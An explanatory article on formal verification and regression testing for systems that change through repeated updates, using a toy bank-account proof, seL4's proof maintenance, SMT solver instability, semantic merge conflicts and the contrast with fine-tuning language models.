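# Formal verification and regression testing for systems that change through repeated updates

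## What proofs and tests say about one version of a system

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what its designers specified. Regression testing reruns existing tests whenever a program changes, to check whether anything that used to work has broken. Engineers rely on both, and both give results about one version of a program. Most programs keep changing after that, as programmers fix bugs and add features. The companies that build AI language models also keep training them after release.

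### A bank account and its proof

A toy bank account is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The account holds a whole-number balance b, which starts at 0 or above. The program has two functions:

```
deduct(a):
    set b to b − a

withdraw(a):
    if a ≤ b, call deduct(a)
```

The helper function `deduct` subtracts the amount `a` from the balance `b` without any checks. Customers can call only `withdraw`, which calls `deduct` if the account holds at least `a` and otherwise leaves `b` unchanged.

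The bank's only requirement is that b never falls below 0. This is a *specification*, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. To prove that the system meets it, we show that b ≥ 0 is an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every step of the system preserves. On its own, deduct does not preserve it, since deduct(15) at b = 10 leaves −5. So deduct needs a *contract*, which states what a function requires of its callers and what it guarantees in return. Callers must make sure that a ≤ b, and deduct guarantees that the new balance will be the old balance minus a. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023), a survey of verified programs in real use, calls these two halves the precondition and the postcondition.

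The whole proof takes four steps.

1. The account opens with b ≥ 0.
2. Suppose b ≥ 0 just before a call to withdraw(a), and suppose a > b. The program does nothing, so b ≥ 0 still holds.
3. Suppose instead that a ≤ b. Then withdraw calls deduct, and the check has just established what deduct's contract requires. The new balance is therefore b − a. Subtracting a from both sides of a ≤ b gives 0 ≤ b − a, so the new balance is at least 0.
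4. No other code changes b. Every call preserves the condition, so it holds after any number of calls, with any amounts, in any order.

Logicians write {P} A {Q} to mean "if P holds before A runs, Q holds afterwards". Step 3 in this notation is {b ≥ 0 and a ≤ b} deduct(a) {b ≥ 0}. If A leads from P to Q, and B leads from Q to R, then A followed by B leads from P to R. People use this rule to build a proof about a large program from proofs about its parts.

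People make mistakes in arguments like this one, especially about longer programs. A *formal proof* is a machine-checked argument that a given version of a system meets its specification on every input the specification covers. One way to produce one is with a *proof assistant*, such as Isabelle, Rocq (known as Coq until 2025) or Lean. Someone writes out the steps, and the assistant accepts them only if each follows by the rules of logic. Engineers have verified compilers and operating-system kernels this way, as *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes.

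An *SMT solver* is more automated. It decides whether logical formulas about numbers, arrays and the like can be satisfied, so we can use it to search for a counterexample to step 3, meaning whole numbers a and b with b ≥ 0, a ≤ b and b − a < 0. The solver reports that there are none, which proves step 3. Deleting the check from withdraw removes the condition a ≤ b, and the solver then finds a counterexample, such as b = 0 and a = 1.

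These tools can also fail to give a useful answer. Huang and colleagues stress that no tool can prove or disprove the correctness of every program in finite time, so a failed proof attempt doesn't show whether the program is correct. The software writer Hillel Wayne gives an example in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. He ran a short function through Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and it correctly found a bug. After he fixed the bug, Dafny warned that a list might be empty, even though the program had already found an element in it by that point. He had to add hints before Dafny could rule this out.

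### What the proof leaves out

If b = 10, the call withdraw(−5) passes the check, since −5 ≤ 10, and raises b to 15. The customer has gained money without depositing any, but the proof is still correct because the specification only forbids negative balances.

The standard verification tools compare a program with its specification and, according to *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, give little help in judging whether the specification captures what people meant. A specification can be wrong even for a small program. Wayne specified a function that should return the element before x in a list, and while checking his essay he discovered that the specification rejected a correct answer for the list [a, r, x, r].

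A proof also has a *trusted base*, which is everything it assumes, such as the hardware model, the proof checker and the specification itself. The argument about the account assumed whole numbers of unlimited size. If a computer stores b as a signed 32-bit integer, the largest value it can hold is 2,147,483,647, and on many machines adding 1 to that gives −2,147,483,648. A customer with the maximum balance who calls withdraw(−1) would then be about two billion in debt. The argument also assumed that nothing else writes to b between the check and the subtraction. The operating-system kernel seL4 has an unusually thorough proof, but seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists the hardware, about 340 lines of assembly code and the start-up code among the things assumed to work correctly.

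The proof is still useful because it reduces what people have to check for errors from every possible sequence of withdrawals to a short list of assumptions, which they can examine one at a time.

### What a test establishes

A test might set b to 10, call withdraw(5), and check that b is 5. If it passes, this version of the program gave the right answer for this input in this state. We also learn something from the test that the proof doesn't show, because the test ran on an actual machine with all its quirks.

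But a version of withdraw with no check at all passes the same test. A second test, withdraw(15) at b = 10, catches that version because the balance drops to −5 instead of staying at 10. If a programmer mistypes the check as a ≤ b + 1, both tests still pass, but withdraw(11) at b = 10 takes the balance to −1. The proof would fail at step 3 for this version, since a ≤ b + 1 does not imply 0 ≤ b − a.

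Testing every possible input is often impractical. In *On the reliability of programs*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra calculated how long it would take to test every multiplication on a machine at his university. The machine multiplied 27-bit numbers, so there were 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, which would take about 30,000 years at 2¹⁴ per second. He concluded that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs "but never to show ...". Wayne points out that this is slightly too strong, because a test does rule out a bug on the exact input it used, and a programmer can completely test a function that has only a handful of possible inputs. A proof can also reduce the number of tests needed. If someone proves that a program treats all inputs of a certain kind alike, testing one of them is enough.

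### What happens when the program changes

The proof of the account depends on the exact check in withdraw and the exact subtraction in deduct. The test result depends on the exact version and on one input. An *update* is any change that yields a new version. After each update, someone has to establish which earlier results still hold, even if all of them do. Dijkstra observed that the formal proofs of his day were so closely tied to how a program stored its data that changing the storage alone would require an entirely new proof. Because proofs depend on the version, seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists which builds of the kernel have proofs and which properties those proofs cover.

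Developers of ordinary software usually check changes by regression testing. A *patch* is a change to source code, and a *regression* is behaviour that was acceptable in an earlier version and is not in a later one. Developers keep a *regression suite*, a set of tests that they rerun, usually automatically, on each new version. When someone discovers that withdraw(11) overdraws an account holding 10, the programmer who corrects the check also adds that case to the suite, because old faults tend to return when a later edit undoes the fix. Running the full suite of a large program can be slow, so engineers often work out which functions a patch could affect and run only the tests that exercise those. This shortcut depends on code having separable parts. A patch to the function that prints bank statements doesn't change the code of withdraw. If nothing that withdraw relies on has changed either,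 earlier test results for it still hold.

### How a fine-tuning run differs from a patch

A language model takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. It writes by picking one and repeating the process. The code that does this is ordinary software. What the model has learned is stored in its *weights*, billions of numbers that represent the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a network. These numbers come from training rather than from a programmer. The model makes a prediction about an example, and an algorithm works out which way to move each weight to improve the prediction, then moves it slightly in that direction. Training repeats these steps many times.

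*Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained model, which changes its weights by the same procedure as the original training. A company might fine-tune a model on medical images, or on examples of polite refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a common way to improve models after release, since developers don't have to repeat the full original training. Each run yields a new version, as a patch does, but fine-tuning differs from patching in how far the change reaches and in what anyone could prove about the result.

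**A fine-tuning run can alter all of a model's behaviour at once.** *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of publicly released models before and after training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, left only 6 to 15 percent of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning, in which training rewards the model for better outputs, left between 68.5 and 96 percent unchanged. But the weights it did change were spread across nearly all the layers of the network, and every answer passes through all of those layers. So even after reinforcement learning, the model has no part like the withdraw function, which testers can skip because the update did not affect it.

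Two versions of a model can have different weights and still give the same answers. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on whether answers change. It describes separate experiments that taught models 1,320 short texts, one per experiment. In each experiment, the text replaced one of the eight examples in a training batch, for 20 to 40 batches in a row. One text associated joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, the model also brought up vermilion when describing sand, polluted water and human skin.

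The spillover was much weaker when the prompts concerned an unrelated theme, such as jobs or countries. It was also slight when the model had already given the key word a probability above roughly one in a thousand in its context. Sun and colleagues could therefore predict a good deal of the damage before training, and they found ways to reduce it by 50 to 95 percent. A training run can alter all of a model's behaviour without always doing so, but there is no guarantee that a given behaviour will stay the same. A programmer can compare two versions of withdraw and see that they are identical, but nobody has such a simple check for a model's answers about sand.

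**"Safe" has no complete formal specification for a language model.** The bank could write its requirement as b ≥ 0. Bengio and colleagues define an AI system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction, but an SMT solver cannot check that definition until someone turns "harm" into a formula. Language models also work in what Bengio and colleagues call open-ended domains, where developers cannot foresee every way people will use a system.

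Developers instead describe the behaviour they want in prose. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains its long public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI calls the meaning of "helpful and safe" "extremely context-dependent" and doubts that explicit rules will ever capture everything that matters. In *Claude's Constitution*, the corresponding document for the Claude models, Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules and accepts that this makes behaviour harder to predict and evaluate. There are good reasons to write such documents in prose, but it leaves room for contradictions. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios that each forced a choice between values. The results exposed conflicting principles and wording that allows several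 readings. Where the models disagreed strongly, violations of the written specification were 5 to 13 times as frequent.

More effort may close part of this gap. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists specifying the desired behaviour as a research problem separate from verifying that a system meets the specification. Partial specifications already work in some cases. If a language model serves bank customers and can access b only by calling withdraw, the proof from the start of this section covers every call the model makes. The proof still holds after any number of fine-tuning runs, because they do not change the code of withdraw. It does not cover whether the model withdrew the money for a fraudster. Automatic translation from English into logic has not solved the specification problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on models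 that carry out tasks, found that such translation tends to produce well-formed formulas that often have the wrong meaning, so a proof built on them can give false assurance.

Most of the evidence about a newly fine-tuned model comes from tests. Developers run a set of prompts, and a *grader*, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether each output passes. They compare the results with those of a *baseline*, usually the previous version of the model. A model often picks its words partly at random, so it can pass on a prompt once and fail on it the next time. Developers therefore need some statistics even to conclude that the model handles a single prompt correctly.

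That leaves a different question open for each kind of system. Programmers who have proved their code correct must check after every patch whether the proof still holds, and redo any part that doesn't. The question for them is whether this work stays practical as patches accumulate. Developers of a language model can run the same test suite after every fine-tuning run, and the model may pass every time. The question for them is what they can conclude about the next model from those results.

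## How a code change breaks a proof

Suppose the bank starts to charge a fee of 1 for each withdrawal. A programmer patches both functions:

```
deduct(a):
    set b to b − a − 1

withdraw(a):
    if a + 1 ≤ b, call deduct(a)
```

The specification is still b ≥ 0, and the new program meets it. The old proof doesn't show this, because it is about the old program. We can go through the proof's four steps to see which still hold.

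1. The account still opens with b ≥ 0. The patch did not touch this, so the step stands.
2. If the check fails, withdraw still does nothing. The argument is the same, but it now covers the case a + 1 > b instead of a > b, so someone has to restate it and check it again.
3. The old contract of deduct promised a new balance of b − a, and the new code breaks that promise. So deduct needs a new contract: callers must make sure that a + 1 ≤ b, and the new balance will be b − a − 1. We have to prove that deduct keeps this contract and that the check in withdraw establishes what it requires. Then we subtract a + 1 from both sides of a + 1 ≤ b, which gives 0 ≤ b − a − 1.
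4. Still no other code changes b, so this step stands too.

The new contract applies to every function that calls deduct. Only withdraw calls it here, but if a hundred functions did, we would have to check that each leaves room for the fee. If the programmer had instead rewritten deduct but kept its contract, we would only have to prove deduct again.

In this example the theorem is still true, but the proof script fails because it subtracts a where it should now subtract a + 1. If the programmer had patched deduct and forgotten withdraw, then withdraw(10) at b = 10 would leave −1, violating the invariant, and no change to the proof could help until someone fixed the code. Sometimes the specification itself changes. If the bank had also promised that a withdrawal lowers the balance by exactly a, the fee would deliberately break that promise, and someone would have to specify the new promise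 before anyone could prove it. A proof can also fail when nobody has touched the program, because a new version of the proof assistant or SMT solver treats the same input differently.

### Rewrites that don't change behaviour

Programmers often reorganise code without changing what it does, which they call *refactoring*. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how often proofs survive it. They took 185 small Lean programs with specifications from a benchmark called VERINA and made 458 rewritten versions, a collection they call RefactorProof. They used five mechanical edits:

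- give the function's result a temporary name before returning it
- move the whole body of the function into a new helper function
- move only the "else" branch into a helper
- swap the two sides of an operation such as addition
- turn "if c then A else B" into "if not c then B else A"

For each version, a separate Lean proof showed that the old and new programs give the same result on every input. Mandiga and Li then ran the old proof, unchanged, against the new program. Because the theorem was still true, any failure came from the way the proof script depended on the code. They tested 46 reference proofs from VERINA and proofs from three AI models specialised in theorem proving. The table shows the share of rewrites for which the unchanged proofs still worked, averaged over programs.

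| Source of the proofs | Temporary name | Code moved to a helper | Sides swapped or condition flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference proofs | 100% | 4.3% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 100% | 13.3% | 72.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 100% | 26.0% | 67.6% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 100% | 26.8% | 72.4% |

Moving a function's body into a helper breaks proofs so often because of how people write proof scripts. All but one of the reference proofs start by replacing the function's name with its body. After the move, this step produces only a call to the helper, so the next instruction, which might apply to an "if" or a sum, has nothing to act on.

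Some of the AI proofs instead stated that the function equals its original body and had Lean confirm this by computation. Lean expands the helper as it computes, so these proofs survived in all 6 tasks involving a helper, compared with 6 of 31 for other strategies. But they failed in all 3 tasks where an edit rewrote the body itself, while proofs that used Lean's simplifier on the function survived in 17 of 19. These numbers are small, and Mandiga and Li chose the categories after seeing the results. Still, they found no proof style that survived every edit.

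The AI proofs did better than the reference proofs even on the same programs, by 15.6 to 20.3 percentage points across all edits. This is weak evidence that AI writes sturdier proofs in general, because the reference proofs were written only to show that the benchmark's answers were correct, and there was no reason to make them last. The AI models, which were small by current standards, found a valid proof for at most 16.4 percent of the tasks in five attempts. Luck also mattered, since when a model found several valid proofs of one program, they usually differed in which rewrites they survived.

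The low survival rates also make maintenance look harder than it was. Mandiga and Li tried to repair the helper failures by adding the helper's name to an instruction already in the script. This one-word edit fixed 51 of the 54 reference proofs where it applied, and 58 of 85 AI proofs. However, the programs were short, with a median of one line among those that had reference proofs, and none of the code edits changed behaviour. Repairing a proof after a patch that does change behaviour, such as the bank's fee, takes more than adding a name.

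Proofs also depend on other proofs. *OPAL* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) classified 27,594 changes to mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, from August 2023 to July 2026. Of these, 41.4 percent only maintained existing mathematics, and 62.1 percent of those maintenance changes touched more than one file.

Much of the work behind the 41.4 percent figure was voluntary tidying, so it is not the rate at which proofs break. In one case, someone used newer automation and lemmas to cut a 25-line proof to two lines. A growing library can therefore make old proofs easier to maintain. The maintenance burden falls more on projects built on top of mathlib, which have to follow its changes even when their own mathematics stays the same.

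### Solver instability

The fee patch is easier to verify with an SMT solver. We update the contract of deduct, and the solver searches for a counterexample to the new step 3, as it did for the old one, and finds none. We don't have to correct the line "subtract a from both sides" because nobody had to write it.

Large programs produce harder questions than this, which mix arithmetic with statements about all objects of some kind. No method can settle every question of that sort. The solver uses rules of thumb to decide what to try first, and developers usually limit it to less than 30 seconds. An edit that doesn't change the logical meaning can still send the search in another direction. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) notes that moving or renaming a function can change the order and the names in the solver's input. A proof that took a second may then time out.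 A developer has to add hints until the solver succeeds again, perhaps in code that someone else wrote, though the timeout doesn't lead the tool to accept a wrong program.

Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023), in *Mariposa*, measured how common this is. They collected 17,043 queries to the solver from six verified software projects. They made 60 variants of each query with each of three methods: shuffling its statements, renaming its symbols, and changing the solver's random seed. They called a query stable if the solver proved at least 95 percent of the variants within a minute, unsolvable if it proved fewer than 5 percent, and unstable if the result fell in between or the three methods gave different verdicts.

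In the newest version of the solver Z3, 2.6 percent of the queries were unstable. The worst project, a security program written in Dafny, had 5.0 percent, or about 100 of its 2,054 queries. Any of those hundred could fail after a harmless edit, and a developer needs every query to pass. The true rate during development is probably higher, because Zhou and colleagues studied finished code whose developers had already dealt with the most annoying cases. They also note that in large teams, instability may appear only after developers merge their separate changes. Raising the time limit to 150 seconds helped only a little, and many queries stayed unstable.

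Upgrading the solver often made queries less stable. Between two versions of Z3 released about a year apart, 285 queries went from stable to unstable. Zhou and colleagues searched the 1,453 changes between those versions and traced 192 of the 285 to just two of them. Both were small edits to the order in which Z3 arranges the parts of an "or" statement, and one added only eight lines and deleted two. Z3's developers had independently identified the same two edits and have since merged a fix.

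There are signs that people can reduce this instability. One of the six projects had almost no unstable queries in any version of Z3, after its developers put a lot of manual work into keeping them simple. *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification* later attributed 78 percent of the instability in existing sets of queries to irrelevant facts in the solver's input, and introduced a tool that filters them out. *Cazamariposas* presented a method for diagnosing and repairing the remaining failures one by one.

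Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, suspect that instability often comes from ordinary engineering faults that someone could find and fix. Others had assumed that it follows from the theoretical limits of solvers. The two edits to Z3 fit the engineering explanation, but it is a conjecture.

### The seL4 kernel since 2009

The seL4 kernel offers the best long-run evidence on how people maintain proofs. A kernel is the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues reported in *seL4* (2009) that their kernel had 8,700 lines of C and its Isabelle proof had about 200,000 lines. The kernel took 2.2 person-years to design and write, and the proof took about 20, including 9 for reusable tools and libraries.

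The kernel changed while they were still proving it correct, which gave them some experience of what re-verification costs.

| Kind of change | Example | Cost of proving again |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisation | Faster code with the same visible behaviour | Low, roughly in proportion to the size of the change |
| Independent new feature | A system call that runs a short series of existing calls, built in one day | Less than one person-week |
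| Large feature that affects many parts | Interrupts, page tables and address spaces, which altered 12% of the existing prototype code and added another 37% | 1.5 to 2 person-years, about 32% of the verification time spent until then |
| Fundamental change to an existing feature | Reply capabilities, less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort |

Reply capabilities took at least half as long to re-verify as the interrupts and address spaces, although they involved roughly a tenth as much code. A capability is a token that lets a program use some object. The kernel had allowed programs to create and delete capabilities only under strict conditions, and many invariants relied on this. A reply capability appears when a message arrives and disappears after one use. The team therefore had to prove that the strict conditions held on many new paths through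 the code. On some paths they did not hold, so the team wrote special-case proofs or changed the invariants. Every changed invariant needed a new proof for the whole kernel.

Invariants generally take a lot of work to prove because any function in the system could break them. If the kernel keeps a list of waiting programs, someone has to show that the functions that edit the list leave it in order and that no other function damages it by accident. About 80 percent of the properties that Klein and colleagues proved were about preserving invariants.

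Bug fixes are a common kind of code change, but the verified C code needed none after the proof was finished, because it had no bugs left that made it depart from its specification.

By 2012 the proof had grown to around 390,000 lines and 22,000 lemmas, which took a computer 8 hours to check, according to Bourke, Daum and colleagues in *Challenges and Experiences in Managing Large-Scale Proofs*. They found that maintenance becomes the main activity over time and that no single person can understand every detail of a proof this large. They also note that a script can fail after someone moves it, even if all the facts it needs are still available, because Isabelle's automatic methods use whatever facts are in the background at that point in the file.

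*Proof Robustness in the seL4 verification* (Klein and Kolanski, 2021) reports that the proof had reached a million lines by 2021. The C code was still around 10,000 lines, so the proof had grown from about 23 lines per line of C to about 100. The team had also proved new theorems about security and the compiled program, and had extended the proofs to three processor architectures, so the higher ratio doesn't mean that patches had made the old theorems harder to maintain.

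### What makes a proof robust

The proof would still hold after the fee patch if the original programmer had written cost(a) for the amount that a withdrawal takes from the account, and defined cost(a) = a. Then `withdraw` would check cost(a) ≤ b, `deduct` would subtract cost(a), and step 3 of the proof would subtract cost(a) from both sides without using the definition. The patch would change only one line, the definition, to cost(a) = a + 1.

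Klein and Kolanski describe the same idea at a larger scale in seL4. Its security proofs are about an abstract specification, which describes what each system call does but not how. Making the C code faster doesn't change the specification or the security proofs, so only the proof that the code matches the specification needs repair. The team also separated the processor-specific parts of some proofs from the parts that hold for all processors.

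But an abstraction only helps with changes that someone foresaw. If the bank introduced a monthly fee that a new function takes directly from b, cost(a) would be no use. In seL4, abstractions did not help with adding support for several processor cores or for *mixed-criticality* systems, where vital and less vital programs share a processor and the kernel has to guarantee each its time. Klein and Kolanski warn that a change that breaks through an abstraction can take a lot of work. Dividing a proof into modules can also conflict with the structure of the code or make the code slower.

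Other methods have similar trade-offs. If a data type can hold only 7-bit numbers, nobody has to prove that an identifier stays within 7 bits, but introducing the type is itself a change, and some types are awkward to use. Automatic proof search is more likely than a handwritten script to still work after a small edit, but building it takes expertise and some foresight about future edits. Klein and Kolanski did not think in 2021 that it could handle a whole kernel proof.

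The team also has a server that checks the proofs after each change to the code and records which version of the proofs belongs to which version of the kernel. This helps people find broken proofs early, though it doesn't prevent the breakage. Sometimes a patch for an unverified platform breaks a proof, even though it should not have affected any.

### Does verification lose tractability?

Verifying each change can take more work as patches accumulate. This is not a loss of tractability in the strict sense, because no tool could decide the correctness of every program even before the first patch.

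Suppose a program has f functions and k invariants, and we have to prove that every function preserves every invariant. That makes f × k small proofs. If a patch rewrites one function and keeps its contract, we have to redo at most k of them, plus the proof of the contract. If it adds an invariant, we need f new ones. These numbers depend on the program's current size, not on how many patches came before, so if f and k stay the same, the thousandth such patch takes about as much proof work as the first. A repaired proof is also as strong as the original, so repeated repairs don't weaken the guarantee.

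Most programs grow. If each release adds one function and one invariant, a program that has n of each needs 2n + 1 new proofs for the next release, because (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1. The work per release therefore rises steadily. Many of these proofs are trivial, but only if programmers keep the parts of the program separate, so that most functions never touch the data a given invariant describes.

Real proofs show a similar curve. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software*, analysed 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of proof, from seL4 and two other large Isabelle projects. They measured the size of a lemma's statement by the number of different definitions it uses, and found that proof length grows with the square of that size, so a statement twice as large tends to have a proof four times as long. The microkerneldude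 blog post *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) concludes from this that lines of proof per line of code is a misleading way to compare projects, since a larger project will look worse even if its proofs are equally good.

*Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, sets out the limits of this finding. In most cases the relationship is much weaker unless one first removes definitions that the proof never uses. The multiplier also varies widely between projects. A wider study of an archive of Isabelle proofs found a good fit for only about 50 of 200 entries, though software verification was well represented among them. These results all concern the length of finished proofs. Proof length grows roughly linearly with the effort of writing a proof, but nobody has shown that the effort of changing one follows the same square law.

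The seL4 project suggests that updating proofs as code changes can stay manageable for a long time. In 2015 Gerwin Klein wrote on the project's mailing list that the team had updated its proofs continually since 2009, and that the work was significant but sustainable. Klein and Kolanski still thought so in 2021 and called it commercially viable. They have an interest in saying this, since their company, Proofcraft, earns its income from such work, and they give no figures for how much work each change took over the years. But work on the proofs has continued, and the seL4 Foundation has since announced that the security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors are complete.

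The team managed this partly by being selective. In the same message, Klein explained that they try to pick changes that fit the way seL4 already works, and that experimental features can sit for a while in a separate, unverified branch. Some features that users want don't fit. *Adapting to demand* (Brecknell, 2020) describes how the team's job had shifted from writing new proofs about a fairly stable kernel to adapting old ones to "rapid and sometimes radical changes". Support for several cores changes the execution model that the proofs rely on, and mixed-criticality support complicates message passing and scheduling, the kernel's two main functions.

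Changes like these have had to wait for funding as well as proofs. The seL4 Foundation's *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation* reports that Proofcraft had set up the framework for proving the roughly 500 C functions of the mixed-criticality version correct, and that the Foundation was looking for funds to finish the proof. The Foundation planned to make that version the default only once the proof was complete.

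## How patches that are safe alone fail together

So far the patches have arrived one at a time, and whoever repaired the proof started from the latest version. Programmers on a team usually work in parallel on separate copies and combine their patches later. Suppose that while one programmer at the bank was writing the fee patch, another was adding a way to send money to a different account. The second programmer worked from the original program and put the new function in a separate file:

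```
transfer(a):
    if a ≤ b, call deduct(a)
```

We can leave out the code that credits the other account. In the original program, transfer, like withdraw, is safe because the check a ≤ b is exactly what the contract of deduct requires. We have already proved that the fee patch is also safe on its own.

Tools such as Git combine the two with a *three-way merge*. The tool compares each programmer's version with their common original, line by line, and keeps both sets of changes unless they touch the same or neighbouring lines. The fee patch edits deduct and withdraw, while the transfer patch only adds a new file, so the tool merges them without complaint:

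```
deduct(a):
    set b to b − a − 1

withdraw(a):
    if a + 1 ≤ b, call deduct(a)

transfer(a):
    if a ≤ b, call deduct(a)
```

If b = 10, the call transfer(10) passes its check because 10 ≤ 10, but deduct then sets b to 10 − 10 − 1 = −1. This is a *semantic conflict*, in which two patches merge without textual overlap but together cause behaviour that neither programmer intended.

We can locate the fault by checking each call to deduct against its contract. Since the fee patch, callers of deduct must ensure that a + 1 ≤ b. The merged program calls deduct in two places. The check in withdraw matches this requirement, but the check in transfer ensures only that a ≤ b, which is not enough when a = b. An SMT solver would report a counterexample at that call, and a programmer could fix it by changing the check in transfer to a + 1 ≤ b, without having to think about how fees and transfers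 might interact in general.

This only works if someone verifies the merged program. The two earlier proofs are about two other versions, neither of which contains the fault. Even then, the proof of the merged program covers only what the specification mentions. After the fix, b never falls below 0, but customers now pay a fee on transfers that the bank may have wanted to charge only for withdrawals.

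### Checking a merge without a specification

Most programs have no contracts or formal specification, so a tool that looks for semantic conflicts needs another standard of correctness. Sousa, Dillig and Lahiri (2018), in *Verified Three-Way Program Merge*, take it from the four programs involved in a merge: the original O, the two changed versions A and B, and the merged program M. Imagine running all four from the same starting state. M is *semantically conflict-free* if the following holds for every starting state and every output:

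- If A's output differs from O's, then M's output equals A's.
- If B's output differs from O's, then M's output equals B's.
- If neither differs from O's, then all four outputs are equal.

We can apply this to transfer(10) at b = 10. O and the fee version A have no transfer function, so we treat the call as doing nothing, which leaves b at 10. The transfer version B leaves b at 0. Since B differs from O, M should also leave b at 0, but it leaves b at −1.

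Sousa and colleagues give an even simpler case, in which two programmers notice that a result is too small by 1. Each adds 1, but on a different line. A text merge keeps both corrections, so the result is now too large by 1. A text merge can also make the opposite mistake of reporting a conflict between two equivalent repairs. This can happen when one programmer reverses a wrong condition and the other swaps the two branches below it, because both edited the same piece of code.

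The definition is deliberately strict. If one patch adds a fee of 1 and another adds a tax of 2, the bank probably wants to charge 3, but no merge can satisfy the definition because M would have to match both A and B, which differ. Sousa and colleagues accept this strictness because a tool cannot determine which combinations people want, and they argue that developers should at least know about each violation.

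Their tool, SafeMerge, checks the definition for Java programs in four steps.

1. It lines up the four versions and separates the code they share from the code that differs. This gives one shared program with holes in it and, for each version, a list of the pieces that fill the holes.
2. It assumes that all variables start with the same values in all four versions.
3. It works through the program. For shared code, it only records which variables each result depends on. If those variables are equal in two versions, the result must be equal too, whatever the code computes. For a hole, it builds a single program that runs the four pieces side by side on separate copies of the variables, with their loops in step where possible.
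4. This produces a formula that relates the final values in the four versions. The solver Z3 then checks whether the formula implies the three conditions above. If it doesn't, SafeMerge gives a warning.

In a real merge from RxJava, a Java library, version A moved the statement that sets the variable `time` from inside a loop to after it. Version B made a call inside the same loop conditional, which could affect another variable, `value`. SafeMerge found that `time` always matches between the original program O and B, and between A and the merged program M, while `value` matches between O and A and between B and M. The merged program therefore keeps both changes, and neither interferes with the other. This result didn't depend on how many times the loop runs or what the call does.

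Sousa and colleagues ran SafeMerge on 52 merges from nine popular Java projects. They left out trivially safe merges, such as those where one side had not changed the function. They compared the results with those of kdiff3, an ordinary text merge tool.

| | SafeMerge proved the merge conflict-free | SafeMerge gave a warning |
|---|---|---|
| kdiff3 merged the text cleanly | 33 | 5, of which 2 were false alarms |
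| kdiff3 reported a conflict, which a developer probably resolved by hand | 6 | 8 |

3 of the 38 clean text merges violated the definition. The 8 violations in the bottom row may not be bugs, because a developer may have dropped someone's change on purpose. SafeMerge took half a second per merge on average.

However, SafeMerge would probably miss the fault in the bank program. It examines one changed function at a time and assumes that the functions each one calls are conflict-free. That assumption is true of deduct, because M contains the version of deduct from the fee patch. The code of transfer is the same in B and M. The conflict appears only when one looks at the two functions together. SafeMerge also doesn't handle programs that run several processes at once.

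### How common semantic conflicts are

Estimates of how often semantic conflicts occur differ widely. Sousa and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Brun and colleagues of nine open-source systems, which found semantic conflicts in 33 percent of the merges that had no textual conflict. *Symbolic Execution to Detect Semantic Merge Conflicts* describes them as rare. Its researchers searched 152 Java projects for suspicious merges, in which both sides had changed the same file or line and the next change looked like a bug fix to the same code. They examined 500 of these by hand and found 55 semantic conflicts. The compiler caught 50 of them, and the other five changed the behaviour of programs that still compiled.

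In one of the five, both programmers had added the same behaviour in different ways, so the merged program could perform it twice. In another, one programmer fixed a faulty method while the other disabled the only call to it, so the fixed method never ran in the merged program.

The estimates probably differ partly because the studies counted different things. Developers notice at once when a merge no longer compiles. The five remaining cases are more dangerous because they are harder to notice, and five is probably an undercount, since the search could find only conflicts that someone had noticed and fixed immediately after the merge. *Comparing static analyses for improved semantic conflict detection* (Santos de Jesus, Borba and colleagues, 2025) notes that project tests and code review often miss such conflicts. Each programmer writes tests for their own change, and a reviewer who reads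 one patch sees nothing wrong with it.

A failed test after a merge doesn't prove that there is a conflict either. If the programmer who wrote transfer had also written a test that transfer(5) takes the balance from 10 to 5, it would fail on the merged program, which leaves 4. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the bank meant to charge for transfers. Santos de Jesus and colleagues give an example where the failure is clearly not a fault, because one programmer's test checks that an unrelated variable is still 0 and the other programmer has legitimately changed it to 1.

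The evidence doesn't support a precise rate, but even a low one matters in a large project that merges many patches a day.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose a program has n optional patches that can be installed in any combination. Each patch can be paired with n − 1 others, and this counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Each patch is either in or out, so there are 2ⁿ possible programs. For n = 20, this gives 190 pairs and 1,048,576 programs. At one minute per check, the pairs would take a little over three hours and the programs about two years. With ten more patches, there would be 435 pairs and more than a billion programs.

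Verification doesn't become hopeless as patches accumulate, because most of those programs never exist. If a team applies 20 patches one after another to a single product, it produces 21 versions, including the original. Customers run the current version, and only that one needs a proof. The proof covers all the interactions between patches in that version, however complicated they are.

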